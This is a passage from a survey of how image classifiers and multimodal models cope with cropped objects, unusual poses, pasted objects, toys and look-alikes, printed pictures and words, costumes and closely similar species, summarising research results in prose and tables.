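| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 89.0% | 17.6 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 15.7 | 5.6 | 9.6 |

On tight crops of every object (96,051 in all), EVA-02's accuracy fell to 58%, slightly below Gemma 4's, although EVA-02 had led by 16 points on whole pictures. Gemma 4 lost 21% of its original accuracy and EVA-02 lost 37%, so Gemma 4's lower starting point doesn't fully explain its smaller loss. Gemma 4 was the only multimodal language model in this test, so the result may not hold for others.

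The 33.5-point difference overstates how much EVA-02 relies on the surroundings. On a whole picture, the model is correct if it names any one of the labelled objects, whereas the crop test requires it to name every object, including tiny ones. The annotators recognised some of these, such as a sock in a photograph of a fountain, only from context. Supervised classifiers are also trained on whole pictures, so small, tight crops differ from their training images in more than the missing surroundings.

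The other crops suggest a smaller effect. When the researchers used only the largest object in each picture, EVA-02 lost 10.8 points. They also expanded crops in every direction until each crop met another labelled object, and kept the 38,628 that contained exactly one labelled object. These showed 82% of the original picture on average, yet EVA-02 scored 13.6 points lower than on whole pictures. Part of that loss probably comes from the stricter scoring. The rest may come from removing neighbouring objects, since a computer mouse is easier to recognise beside a keyboard. For 92% of the pictures, EVA-02 could name at least one object from its crop alone.

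*Contemplating real-world object classification* reported that cropping instead raised accuracy on ObjectNet. Some of the gain may come from enlarging the object, but the reversal also makes sense if models rely on context. An object's surroundings help identify it in most web photographs, but they are misleading in ObjectNet because its photographers put things in unusual places.

A hypothetical example shows why a good classifier should make some of these mistakes. Suppose that in some photographs the animal is too blurred to tell whether it is a cow or a dog, and that 98% of these photographs show pastures and 2% show beaches. Suppose also that 95% of the animals in the pasture photographs are cows, compared with only 20% in the beach photographs.

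- A classifier that ignores the setting does best by always answering "cow", and is right on 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 93.5% of the photographs.
- A classifier that answers "cow" on pastures and "dog" on beaches is right on 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 94.7%.

The second classifier is more accurate, but it mislabels every blurred cow on a beach. It would score zero on a test made only of those cows, although they account for just 0.4% of the photographs. However, a classifier that mislabels a sharp, well-lit cow because of the sand around it gives the setting too much weight, since the animal itself provides enough evidence.

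People also use context, as ReImageNet's annotators did when telling sunscreen from body paint. People and classifiers may differ mainly in how readily they disregard context when the object is clear.

### Unusual poses

Photographs of overturned buses are rare, but a computer can draw one from any angle. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and rendered them against a plain grey background. To check that the pictures were realistic enough, they first tested the classifier Inception-v3 on 36 ordinary views of each object. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% on ImageNet's photographs.

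They then chose each object's rotation, position and distance at random. For the typical object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly. This figure reflects apparent size as well as rotation, because distant objects look small and most of the correct answers were for objects near the camera. Rotation alone also caused failures. In a test that held the distance fixed and changed only how far the objects tipped forwards and sideways, 83% of the poses led to a wrong label for all 15 four-wheeled vehicles.

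Most of the mistakes were not confident. The typical confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones. But across the 30 objects, the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 still included 797 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. These confident mistakes occurred at all angles and distances.

Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of vehicles in odd poses that the network mislabelled, and they reproduced those poses with their 3D models, so the failures were not limited to computer graphics. The researchers searched for poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, and AlexNet and ResNet-50 mislabelled more than 99% of them too. Training on such renderings did little to improve accuracy on other objects in the same categories, so the networks had learned more about particular 3D models than about categories such as buses.

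Random rotation makes a bus seen from below as common as one seen from the side, so the 3% accuracy does not show how often a classifier would be right on traffic photographs. If 1% of photographs showed vehicles in random poses and the rest showed ordinary views, accuracy would fall only from 83% to about 82.2%. But that 1% may include the cases that matter most for a self-driving car, such as an overturned truck.

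Newer models probably handle rotation better, because the best image-text models now do well on ObjectNet, which includes many rotated household objects. This evidence is indirect, though, since ObjectNet includes only poses that people could arrange at home.

### Pasted objects

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. They tested object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object they find and label it. At some positions, the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant "chair". Its results for other objects changed too, even where the elephant didn't touch them. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it changed a chair's label to "couch".

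To find out how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects step by step across 29 pictures and compared the detections before and after. By a fairly loose criterion, the original detections changed substantially at 20.6% of the positions, often because the pasted object had covered something. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5%. A pasted object can therefore change the detection of objects it doesn't cover, but this happens much less often than the living-room example suggests.

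A picture of a partly hidden cat, which a detector had labelled "zebra", shows how the surroundings can interfere. The researchers changed different parts of the picture and left the cat's own pixels alone:

| What the detector received | Label |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | zebra |
| Only the contents of the box around the cat | zebra |
| Only the cat's own pixels | cat |
| The cat's own pixels, with random noise outside the box | dog |

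The detector's label for the cat thus depended on pixels outside the cat. One cause is that detectors compute features from rectangular regions, which include some background, and each feature also depends on a wide area around its position.

Pasted pictures may exaggerate the problem in two other ways. The cut-out has unnaturally sharp edges, and the object may appear in an unlikely setting, such as an elephant in a living room. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects within the same picture to avoid unusual combinations of categories, though the copies still had sharp edges. The detectors still made mistakes, in one case labelling a cow's foot near a television a "remote". Because these detectors date from 2018, the percentages do not carry over to present-day classifiers.

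### Answers from a tenth of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm that replaces an image's pixels with a neutral value, starting with those that matter least to the classifier's answer. It stops when replacing more would push the classifier's confidence below a chosen limit. The remaining pixels are enough on their own to produce the same confident answer.

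On average, 9% of an ImageNet picture's pixels were enough for Inception-v3 to reach a confidence of at least 0.9. These pixels were scattered but concentrated along the picture's borders, while the object is usually near the middle. In a picture of a pizza, they lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In pictures of a traffic light and a street sign, they lay in the sky.

Four participants who saw only such remnants of CIFAR-10's small pictures, with 5% of the pixels, were right 19% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people seeing whole pictures reach about 94%. New networks trained and tested only on the remnants did almost as well as networks using whole pictures. For one design, ResNet20, both scored 92.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the benchmark, which a network can use without any fault in its training.

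This conclusion is open to doubt because a trained network saw the whole picture before the algorithm chose which pixels to keep, so the choice itself may reveal the network's answer. If the algorithm tended to keep the upper corners for ships and the lower ones for frogs, for instance, a new network could learn to tell them apart by the pixels' positions without recognising anything. Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached only about 50% accuracy. A second network of the same design as the first, trained on whole pictures, was right on only 26% of the images reduced to the pixels kept for the first.

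The experiment shows that a classifier can be highly confident when the object isn't visible. It doesn't show that the classifier ignores the pizza, because a few pixels of table can be sufficient for the answer "pizza" even if the pizza would be sufficient too. The remnants are also linked to ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, they were smaller for pictures that the networks got wrong, even though the networks were less confident on those pictures, which would normally mean that they needed more pixels to reach the limit. Averaging the answers of several networks made the remnants larger and raised accuracy.

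### Familiar things with one detail changed

A person in a bear costume may differ from a bear in only one visible detail, such as a zip. To notice the costume, a model has to use that detail even though everything else in the picture suggests a bear. Researchers have tested multimodal language models on a similar problem by changing one detail of a familiar thing and asking about it.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing five-legged dogs and three-legged birds. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other patterns. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. The models counted the altered animals' legs correctly 2% of the time. Across all seven kinds of picture, they were right 17% of the time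 and gave the expected answer, such as four legs for a dog, 76% of the time.

Later tests found the same tendency in newer models, to varying degrees. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four.

| Test | Models | Right on unaltered pictures | Right on altered pictures | Expected answer on altered pictures |
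|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | five from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |

The higher score in the last row is weak evidence of progress, because the pictures and questions differ between rows. Among the 2026 models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best score on unaltered pictures (96.9%) but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 reached 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered these scores. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points.

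In *CounterCount*, 77% of the models' wrong answers were exactly the usual number. Poor counting doesn't explain the results, because miscounts would have varied. The models also made poor use of information they had. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision networks, and it distinguished the altered leg counts with 95% accuracy.

Recognising the subject seems to trigger the expected answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Alzahrani and colleagues made the subject harder to recognise by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation came from the picture, not the wording.

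The models gave the usual number of legs or ears about two thirds of the time when an animal was missing one, compared with 22–36% of the time when it had an extra one.

How far the models fall short of people depends on the test. In *CounterCount*, people got 97.5% of the altered pictures right, but that score counts only the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, which hides individual mistakes. In Vo and colleagues' study, participants worked under time limits and scored between about 45% and 96%. Some of those pictures were evidently hard for people in a hurry, though even the lowest of these scores is well above the models' average.

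The results are better evidence about how models handle details than about how they assign labels. A model that overlooks a dog's fifth leg would still correctly classify the picture as a dog. Relying on expectation is also sure to fail on the altered pictures, whereas "four" is the right answer for nearly all real dogs. The tendency to rely on expectation varies with the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 was right on 85% of the edited pictures from industry, more often than on the originals.

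Training can reduce the tendency for a particular kind of picture. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. Before training, both models scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals, although they could count legs almost perfectly when no expectation interfered. After training, they scored between 22% and 35%. The gains on other altered things were smaller and less consistent.

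## Tests with toys, statues, costumes and printed pictures

Whether a classifier should label a toy revolver "revolver" depends on what the label is for. The label is right for a program that sorts a toy shop's photographs, but it may cause a false alarm if a security camera uses it.

Benchmarks sometimes choose the correct answer arbitrarily. *MVP-Bench* (2024), a test for multimodal language models, contains two pictures of a man that differ in his clothes. In one he is dressed as a prisoner, and the model must choose his role from options that include a real convict, an actor in a film and a comedian on stage. The official answer is the real convict, although an actor could wear the same clothes.

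Objects with ReImageNet's "rendition" tag keep their ordinary label. For instance, a woollen cucumber has the labels "cucumber" and "wool" as well as the tag. Every "triceratops" picture has to be a rendition because no photographs of live ones exist.

Naming what a toy represents, noticing that it is a toy, and acting differently because of it are separate abilities, and most tests measure just one. A classifier that labels a toy elephant "elephant" has named it correctly but hasn't shown that it can tell toys from animals. A robot that doesn't reach for a photograph of a bottle has acted correctly, even if it can't name the bottle.

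### Naming what a toy or drawing represents

Volkov and colleagues compared accuracy on all 31,448 pictures that have one valid label with accuracy on the 410 of them that are renditions.

| Model | Type | All single-label pictures | Renditions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal | 77.9% | 75.6% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 76.0% | 74.6% | −1.3 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal | 74.5% | 72.9% | −1.6 |
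| SigLIP 2 (largest) | image-text | 89.7% | 85.9% | −3.8 |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.5% | 87.3% | −4.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 90.8% | 84.9% | −5.9 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 88.8% | 79.0% | −9.8 |

Every model did worse on renditions. With only 410 pictures, chance can shift a score by about four points, so GPT-5.4's drop of 2.3 points may be due to chance. EfficientNetV2's drop of 9.8 points is too large for chance to explain, and its error rate nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%.

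Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps models cope with toys and drawings. The multimodal models' small drops in accuracy fit this explanation. But EVA-02 and SigLIP 2 had drops of about the same size, even though only SigLIP 2 learned by matching pictures with captions. A model with a small drop can still make many mistakes. EVA-02 was wrong on 13% of the renditions and GPT-5.4 on 24%, though part of GPT-5.4's error rate comes from having to answer without a list of labels.

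These losses are modest compared with those of older programs. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015) tested the methods of the time on 50 categories, each with about as many artworks as photographs. All the methods did best on photographs alone, and almost all, including deep networks, did much worse when artworks were included. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a program searched for paintings of 11 kinds of object. When the program had learned from paintings, 98% of its top five results were correct, compared with 66% when it had learned from photographs.

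Models can still misdescribe objects made of an unusual material. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, used a camera on a robot arm to photograph ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. Eight open models described each object in a few words. One called a black plastic wing nut a piece of chocolate with a light brown filling, and another called a black plastic bolt a firearm with a visible barrel and grip.

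The researchers scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a description's wording matches one written by a person. All eight models scored lower on the plastic objects. The score of the best model, Qwen 2.5 VL, fell from 1.43 to 0.60 on a scale that runs to 10.

Plastic may not be the main cause, because the two sets contain different objects. Only a hammer, a screwdriver and an adjustable wrench appear in both. Six of the ten plastic objects are nuts and bolts, which may be harder to recognise from above than pliers or a multimeter. The human descriptions also include the word "plastic", so a model that wrote "green hammer" would lose points for leaving out the material even though it named the object. Four of the eight models scored higher on the plastic set under ROUGE, another measure of shared wording.

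### Telling a toy animal from a live one

Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested whether CLIP can tell look-alikes from real objects. Their dataset, RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), contains about 1,200 pictures in 16 categories, such as elephants, snakes and cars. About 700 show look-alikes, including toys, statues, drawings and things that resemble the object by accident.

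The program was given the category and only had to choose between two captions, such as "A photo of a real elephant" and "An image of an object that looks like a elephant". With this pair, the program was right on 81% of the pictures, the best result of any pair. Other wordings did much worse, some as low as 58% or 59%. Since look-alikes make up about 58% of the set, a program that always answered "look-alike" would also be right about 58% of the time.

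Cohen and colleagues then looked for the difference between real things and look-alikes in CLIP's image embeddings, which in the version they used are strings of 512 numbers. To test elephants, for example, they took these steps:

1. For each of the other 15 categories, average the embeddings of the real pictures, and separately average those of the look-alikes.
2. Subtract the real average from the look-alike average, which gives one difference per category.
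3. Average the 15 differences. The result is a direction in the space of embeddings that leads from real things towards look-alikes.
4. Measure how far each elephant picture's embedding points in this direction, and call the picture a look-alike if the result exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example with two numbers per picture, real dogs average (0.8, 0.1) and toy dogs (0.7, 0.4), so subtracting real from toy gives (−0.1, 0.3). Real snakes average (0.3, 0.2) and toy snakes (0.4, 0.5), which gives (0.1, 0.3). The average of the two differences is (0, 0.3). To test a car with the embedding (0.5, 0.7), the program multiplies each number by the matching number in the average difference and adds the products, which gives 0 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another car at (0.5, 0.3) gets 0.09. A threshold of 0.15 would label the first car a toy and the second one real, although the average difference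 was calculated only from dogs and snakes.

With CLIP's real embeddings, the direction alone was right on 88% of the pictures. The researchers also combined it with the captions by moving each caption's embedding along the direction:

new caption = (1 − α) × old caption + α × direction

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the direction's weight. For the "real" caption, they subtracted the direction instead of adding it. The table shows how this changed the results when the first caption was "A photo of a real {object}".

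| Second caption | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| An image of an object that looks like a {object} | 81% | 89% |
| An artificial {object} | 74% | 88% |
| An image of a {object} look-alike | 64% | 77% |
| {object} pareidolia | 61% | 94% |

A single shifted caption and a threshold gave the highest accuracy, about 95%. This required an α of around 0.75, so the direction contributed more than the words.

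The pictures' embeddings were the same in all of these tests. Since 512 numbers are enough to separate 88% of the pictures correctly, the embeddings must already contain information about what is real, some of which was left unused in the comparison with ordinary captions. The direction also worked on categories that were not used to compute it, so it captures something that toy elephants share with toy cars.

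These pictures may have something other than toys in common. Photographs of statues and toys may have plainer backgrounds than photographs of wild animals, and drawings differ from photographs in many ways. Cohen and colleagues varied the materials, colours, viewpoints and lighting to reduce such cues, but could hardly remove them all. They also tried several thresholds and values of α and reported the best, so the results are somewhat better than they would be on new pictures.

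A search of 12 million web pictures is a more independent test. When the query was just the object's name, human judges found that only 23% of the top five results showed a real example. Moving the query away from the look-alikes raised this to 78%. The same change raised the share from 66% to 83% when the query was "a photo of a real {object}". CLIP's training captions may partly explain the poor results for bare names, since someone who posts a picture of a toy elephant may just write "elephant".

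Shifting the embeddings also changed the captions a program wrote from them. For the same picture, the program wrote "Handmade sculpture of a spider" after a shift in one direction and "A close-up of a jumping spider" after a shift in the other. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had to choose the direction themselves.

Multimodal language models face a similar problem with optical illusions, where something looks different from how it really is. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models about both the appearance and the reality in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. In one illusion, two red circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small black circles looks bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for the majority answers of human participants.

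The researchers then altered the pictures so that the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14% of the altered versions of illusions it had originally got right. It usually still answered that the circles were the same size. The majority answer from people was right every time. GPT-4o seems to have recognised a famous illusion and given the textbook answer, much as newer models count four legs on a five-legged dog.

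When the researchers removed the surrounding circles and similar distractions from the altered pictures, GPT-4o's score rose to 52%, which supports this explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 0% with the distractions and only 12% without them, so something else must also have caused its mistakes.

### Faces in objects that have none

People often see a face in an electrical outlet or a piece of wood, an experience called pareidolia, while knowing that nobody is there. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Wardle and colleagues in which the brain first responded to such an object as if it were a face, then corrected the error within about a quarter of a second.

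*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested whether models make the same distinction. It used photographs of objects in which people had marked a face and recorded whether it looked human, animal, cartoonish, alien or none of these. Six models had to choose from the same five categories, with "human" defined as "a human face". The study focused on the faces that people had not called human.

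A model that labels a picture "human" may be responding to the face or to something else in the picture. To test this, Chen and colleagues made three comparison pictures from each of 400 photographs: a piece of the background, the face cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch in the face's average colour. If the label depends on the face, it should be much rarer for these pictures. The table shows how often each model gave the label "human".

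| Model | Face in an object | Background | Shuffled face | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP, larger version | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |
| Supervised ViT | 5% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but they made different mistakes. LLaVA-1.5 responded to the face but mistook it for a human one. Qwen2-VL answered "human" just as often when there was no face, and did so for every plain patch. When asked to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person each time. It also described a person when the researchers gave it no picture, so its answers came from the question rather than the picture.

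SmolVLM did best, rarely answering "human" for objects but doing so for almost all photographs of real people. The supervised ViT also rarely answered "human", correctly, but it did so slightly more often for the background than for the faces, so its low rate doesn't mean it can tell them apart.

Both versions of CLIP labeled shuffled faces "human" far more often than intact ones. CLIP always picks the caption that best matches the picture, and the caption for the fifth category was "none of the above", which doesn't describe anything visible. Chen and colleagues then replaced each caption with four new ones, including "a texture or pattern that is not a face" for the fifth category. With these captions, the smaller version labeled as "human" 36% of the faces in objects, 22% of the shuffled faces and none of the plain patches. Adding a "none of these" option therefore helps CLIP only if its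 caption describes what the leftover pictures look like.

The wording of the prompt mattered just as much for LLaVA-1.5. It labeled 11% of the faces in objects "human" when the prompt gave only the category names, and 59% when the prompt defined each category as a kind of face. The rate rose to 96% with another prompt, which mentioned that the picture might contain "a face-like pattern" and extended "human" to human-like patterns, but the model then also labeled every plain patch "human".

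All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The comparison pictures would be useful for testing any model, because a high rate of "human" answers means little without the model's rate of "human" answers on blank patches for comparison.

Face detectors made the opposite mistake. RetinaFace, a widely used one, found a face in only about 1% of the marked regions. Whether that is good performance again depends on the purpose. A camera that counts visitors should ignore electrical outlets, but a program meant to match human perception should detect the faces people see in them.

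### Photographs of objects, and what a second sensor adds

A photograph of a bottle has the same colours, outline and texture as the bottle. *PointVLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot would mistake a photograph for the real object. The two-armed robot had learned to pick up laundry detergent from a conveyor belt and pack it into a box. The researchers replaced the detergent with a screen showing a photograph of it. The difference was obvious from the side, but the two looked much alike from the camera above the belt.

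Two robot control models that used only ordinary camera images, OpenVLA and DexVLA, tried to grasp the photograph, DexVLA repeatedly. PointVLA, which is DexVLA with added depth measurements, did not reach for it. The depth measurements probably explain the difference, because PointVLA and DexVLA are otherwise so similar. Li and colleagues do not report how many times they ran the test, so the result is an example and cannot be used as an error rate.

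Despite the failure, the camera images may have contained the information needed to tell the picture from real detergent. The robots had learned by imitating demonstrations of packing real detergent, which wouldn't teach a model to leave a picture of detergent alone. If the training had included examples of photographs to ignore, the models might have learned to notice the edge of the screen.

In the worst case, though, no amount of training would help. A camera records how much light arrives from each direction, but not how far the light has travelled. For a simple camera,

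height in the image = constant × height of the object ÷ distance

A 30 cm tall bottle seen from 1 metre away appears the same size as a 15 cm tall picture of it seen from half a metre. If the picture also reproduces the bottle's colours and shading perfectly, the camera records the same pixels for both. A classifier that receives only those pixels must give both the same label and confidence. Real prints and screens are rarely so perfect, and a visible border, a reflection or a pattern of dots may reveal that the object is a picture. But these clues can disappear when the picture fills the frame, or when a program shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels.

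A second image from a slightly different position supplies some of the missing information, because near things shift more than distant ones:

shift in pixels = constant × distance the camera moved ÷ distance to the point

Suppose the constant is 1,000 pixels and the camera moves sideways by 5 cm. A point on the front of a bottle 1 metre away shifts by 50 pixels, and a point 10 cm further back shifts by about 45. If the bottle is instead shown on a screen 1 metre away that faces the camera, both points shift by 50 pixels. The difference of about five pixels is easy to measure, but at 10 metres it shrinks to about 0.05 pixels. So motion is a good check for a phone held near a face, but a poor one for a figure across the street.

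A depth sensor measures distances more directly, for example by timing reflected light. Skin, paper and screens can look alike in visible light, but they reflect or give off infrared light differently, and infrared cameras can detect the difference. Face-recognition systems combine these measurements in liveness checks, which test whether a living person is in front of the camera. They may also ask the person to blink or turn their head.

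| Check | What it can reveal | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | a flat print or screen | a statue, a mask, a person in costume |
| Camera motion | a flat print or screen nearby | a statue, a mask, anything far away |
| Blinking or turning the head | a still photograph | a video, a person in a mask |
| Infrared | materials that don't resemble skin | a material chosen to resemble skin |

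A liveness check can make two kinds of mistake: it can accept a fake or reject a real person. The share of fakes it catches is of little use without the share of real people it rejects. Suppose a check rejects 99% of printed photographs and 1% of real people, and one attempt in 1,000 involves a photograph. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 involve photographs, and the check rejects 99 of them. It also rejects 999 real people, so about nine in ten of its alarms are false, even though both rates look good. A real check's measured rate of catching fakes applies only to the kinds of fake it was tested on.

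None of these checks would help much with the person in the bear costume, who is solid and moves like a living thing. A depth sensor can tell a bear from a poster of a bear, but a costume differs from a bear only in its details and proportions, so the system still has to tell them apart by appearance.

Depth measurements can also help robots with real objects. Li and colleagues trained robots to pick up bread from a foam sheet 3 mm thick, then replaced it with a sheet 52 mm thick. The models without depth measurements recognised the bread but reached down to the old height, while PointVLA, which uses depth measurements, adjusted and picked it up.

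Printed faces cause a similar problem for face detection. In an informal test described in *Enhancing Border Security and Countering Terrorism Through Computer Vision* (2023), a face-detection system's only false detections were faces printed on people's clothes. Detecting a printed face isn't an error in itself, but the system would then have checked the face against databases as if it belonged to another person.

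Using a printed face to impersonate someone is harder. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) explains that the attack probably fails if the program detects the wearer's real face with much higher confidence than the printed one. The wearer can avoid this by covering their real face with their hands. These attacks are deliberate, so they don't show how often a T-shirt causes errors by accident.

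### Printed words

Words in a picture can also affect the label. ReImageNet's annotators marked objects that can be identified only by reading the text on them, and 284 of these appear in pictures with one valid label. The table shows changes relative to all single-label pictures.

| Model | Accuracy when text identifies the object | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6% | +15.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 87.3% | +12.8 |
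| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | +9.5 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 96.1% | +6.4 |
| EVA-02 | 95.4% | +3.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 86.3% | −4.5 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 82.0% | −6.7 |

People would find these objects the hardest to identify without reading. The multimodal models did better on them than on other objects, which suggests that they read and used the text. The two EfficientNet models did worse than usual but still got more than 80% right, so other features of the pictures must often have been enough to identify the objects.

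The annotators chose these pictures because the text gives the right answer, so the results can only show that reading helps. Text can also mislead a model. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

CLIP's training helps explain this mistake. The text in a web picture, such as a brand name on a box, often repeats words in the caption, so reading it helps CLIP match the picture to its caption. The paper label doesn't have to change the similarities much, because a small lead is enough to make CLIP nearly certain. If the label raises the similarity with "iPod" from 0.21 to 0.30 while "apple" stays at 0.27, CLIP's confidence in "iPod" over "apple" is 0.95.

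Someone put that label there to cause an error, but ordinary objects can also carry misleading words. A cardboard box may be printed with the name of its former contents, and a shirt may advertise a drink. A model that ignored all text would avoid these mistakes but lose the advantage shown in the table. Ideally, it would read the word and detect that it is on a sticker, which again requires telling a thing from a representation of it.

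### Costumes and disguises

Few researchers have tested whether models can tell a person in an animal costume from an animal. The closest recent work is on fursuits, custom-made animal costumes worn at conventions. *Fursee* (Wu, 2026) reports that no public benchmark exists for such pictures and introduces a collection of 379 photographs of 83 costumes. The models had to find other pictures of the same costume. Claude Opus 4.8 found 85% of them, GPT-5.5 70% and Qwen3.7-Plus 47%, while a program trained for the task found 93%.

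The test may have used as few as 60 matches, since all four percentages are multiples of one sixtieth. Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 would then be nine pictures. More importantly, every picture showed a costume, so the test didn't measure whether the models could tell a person in costume from an animal.

The first stage of Wu's program finds the costumes' heads. To stop it from mistaking human faces for them, Wu added about 14,000 human faces to the training pictures as a second category. Training on costume pictures alone had evidently not been enough to teach the program the difference. Someone who wanted a wildlife classifier to recognise costumes could likewise add them as a separate category, if they could collect enough examples.

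Multimodal language models can sometimes recognise a costume. *CASP* (2025), a study of how to make such models smaller, includes a picture that LLaVA-1.5 described as "a man dressed in a giraffe costume" on a tennis court. After one method compressed the model to about two bits per weight, the model still described a giraffe costume, but said it was standing in a field and did not mention a person inside. This is a single picture, and the compression was extreme.

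Researchers have studied disguised faces more thoroughly. The *Sejong Face Database* (2021) tested four programs on people with beards, wigs, make-up and other additions. The programs found 98% to 100% of the faces with a real beard, a false moustache, make-up or a wig. They did worst on faces with both glasses and a mask over the nose and mouth. The best program, which used infrared as well as visible light, scored 95% overall.

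The pattern was similar for recognising whose face it is, which is harder than finding a face. In *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (2018), the three best programs easily matched two pictures of a person whose hair had changed, while most of the pairs that all three missed had something covering part of the face. If the same holds for costumes, a face painted with whiskers should cause little trouble, and a full bear's head, which neither study included, should cause a lot.

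For a self-driving car, recognising a costume matters less than treating the wearer as a pedestrian. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) reports that children helped Google test its cars' sensors and software at Halloween, so that the cars would act cautiously around children even when they wore unfamiliar costumes. Waymo (2019), the company that grew out of that project, published a video of its cars meeting people in inflatable dinosaur costumes and said its system recognises that something strange is going on. Neither account gives an error rate.

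Reflective strips, which roadway workers wear so that drivers notice them, also appeared to confuse the automatic braking systems in a Honda and a Mazda. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* describes these tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. The institute could not explain the result or say how many other cars have the same problem.

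## Tests on closely similar species, objects and faces

The Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder look alike because of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages adapt to similar surroundings in similar ways. Unlike a costume, which usually has a visible giveaway such as a zip, a snake may show no sign that it isn't the species it resembles. Volkov and colleagues therefore had to trace a photograph to a biologist in Utah before correcting its label. This isn't proof, since the biologist could have photographed the snake abroad, but it makes an American snake much more likely than a Saharan one.

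Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, had an expert relabel the validation pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets. These species differ only slightly, while a single species can vary a lot. Northern weasels, for instance, are brown in summer and white in winter. The features that distinguish the species may also not be visible in the picture. The expert judged 30% of the "mink" pictures ambiguous, for reasons such as the animal being far away or hidden, and in one case could identify only the genus, *Mustela*.

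The official label was right for 68% of the pictures labelled "mink", 44% of those labelled "weasel", 32% of those labelled "polecat" and 2% (one picture out of 50) of those labelled "black-footed ferret". Most of the pictures labelled as black-footed ferrets, an endangered wild species, showed domestic ferrets. These descend from the European polecat and can still interbreed with it, so even experts may struggle to tell the two apart. People often rely on the surroundings instead, since an animal photographed on a sofa is probably a domestic ferret.

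Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine-grained categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. Averaging cancels out random errors, but people who can't tell two species apart tend to make the same mistake.

### What an average can hide

In 2026, Kisel and colleagues tested models on the 159 pictures that the expert had assigned to one of these four categories, after renaming the last category "domestic ferret". The models could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table shows how often their answers matched the expert's labels.

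| Model | All 159 | Weasel (26) | Mink (40) | Polecat (28) | Domestic ferret (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 92% | 100% | 98% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 100% | 95% | 18% | 100% |
| EVA-02 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 60% |
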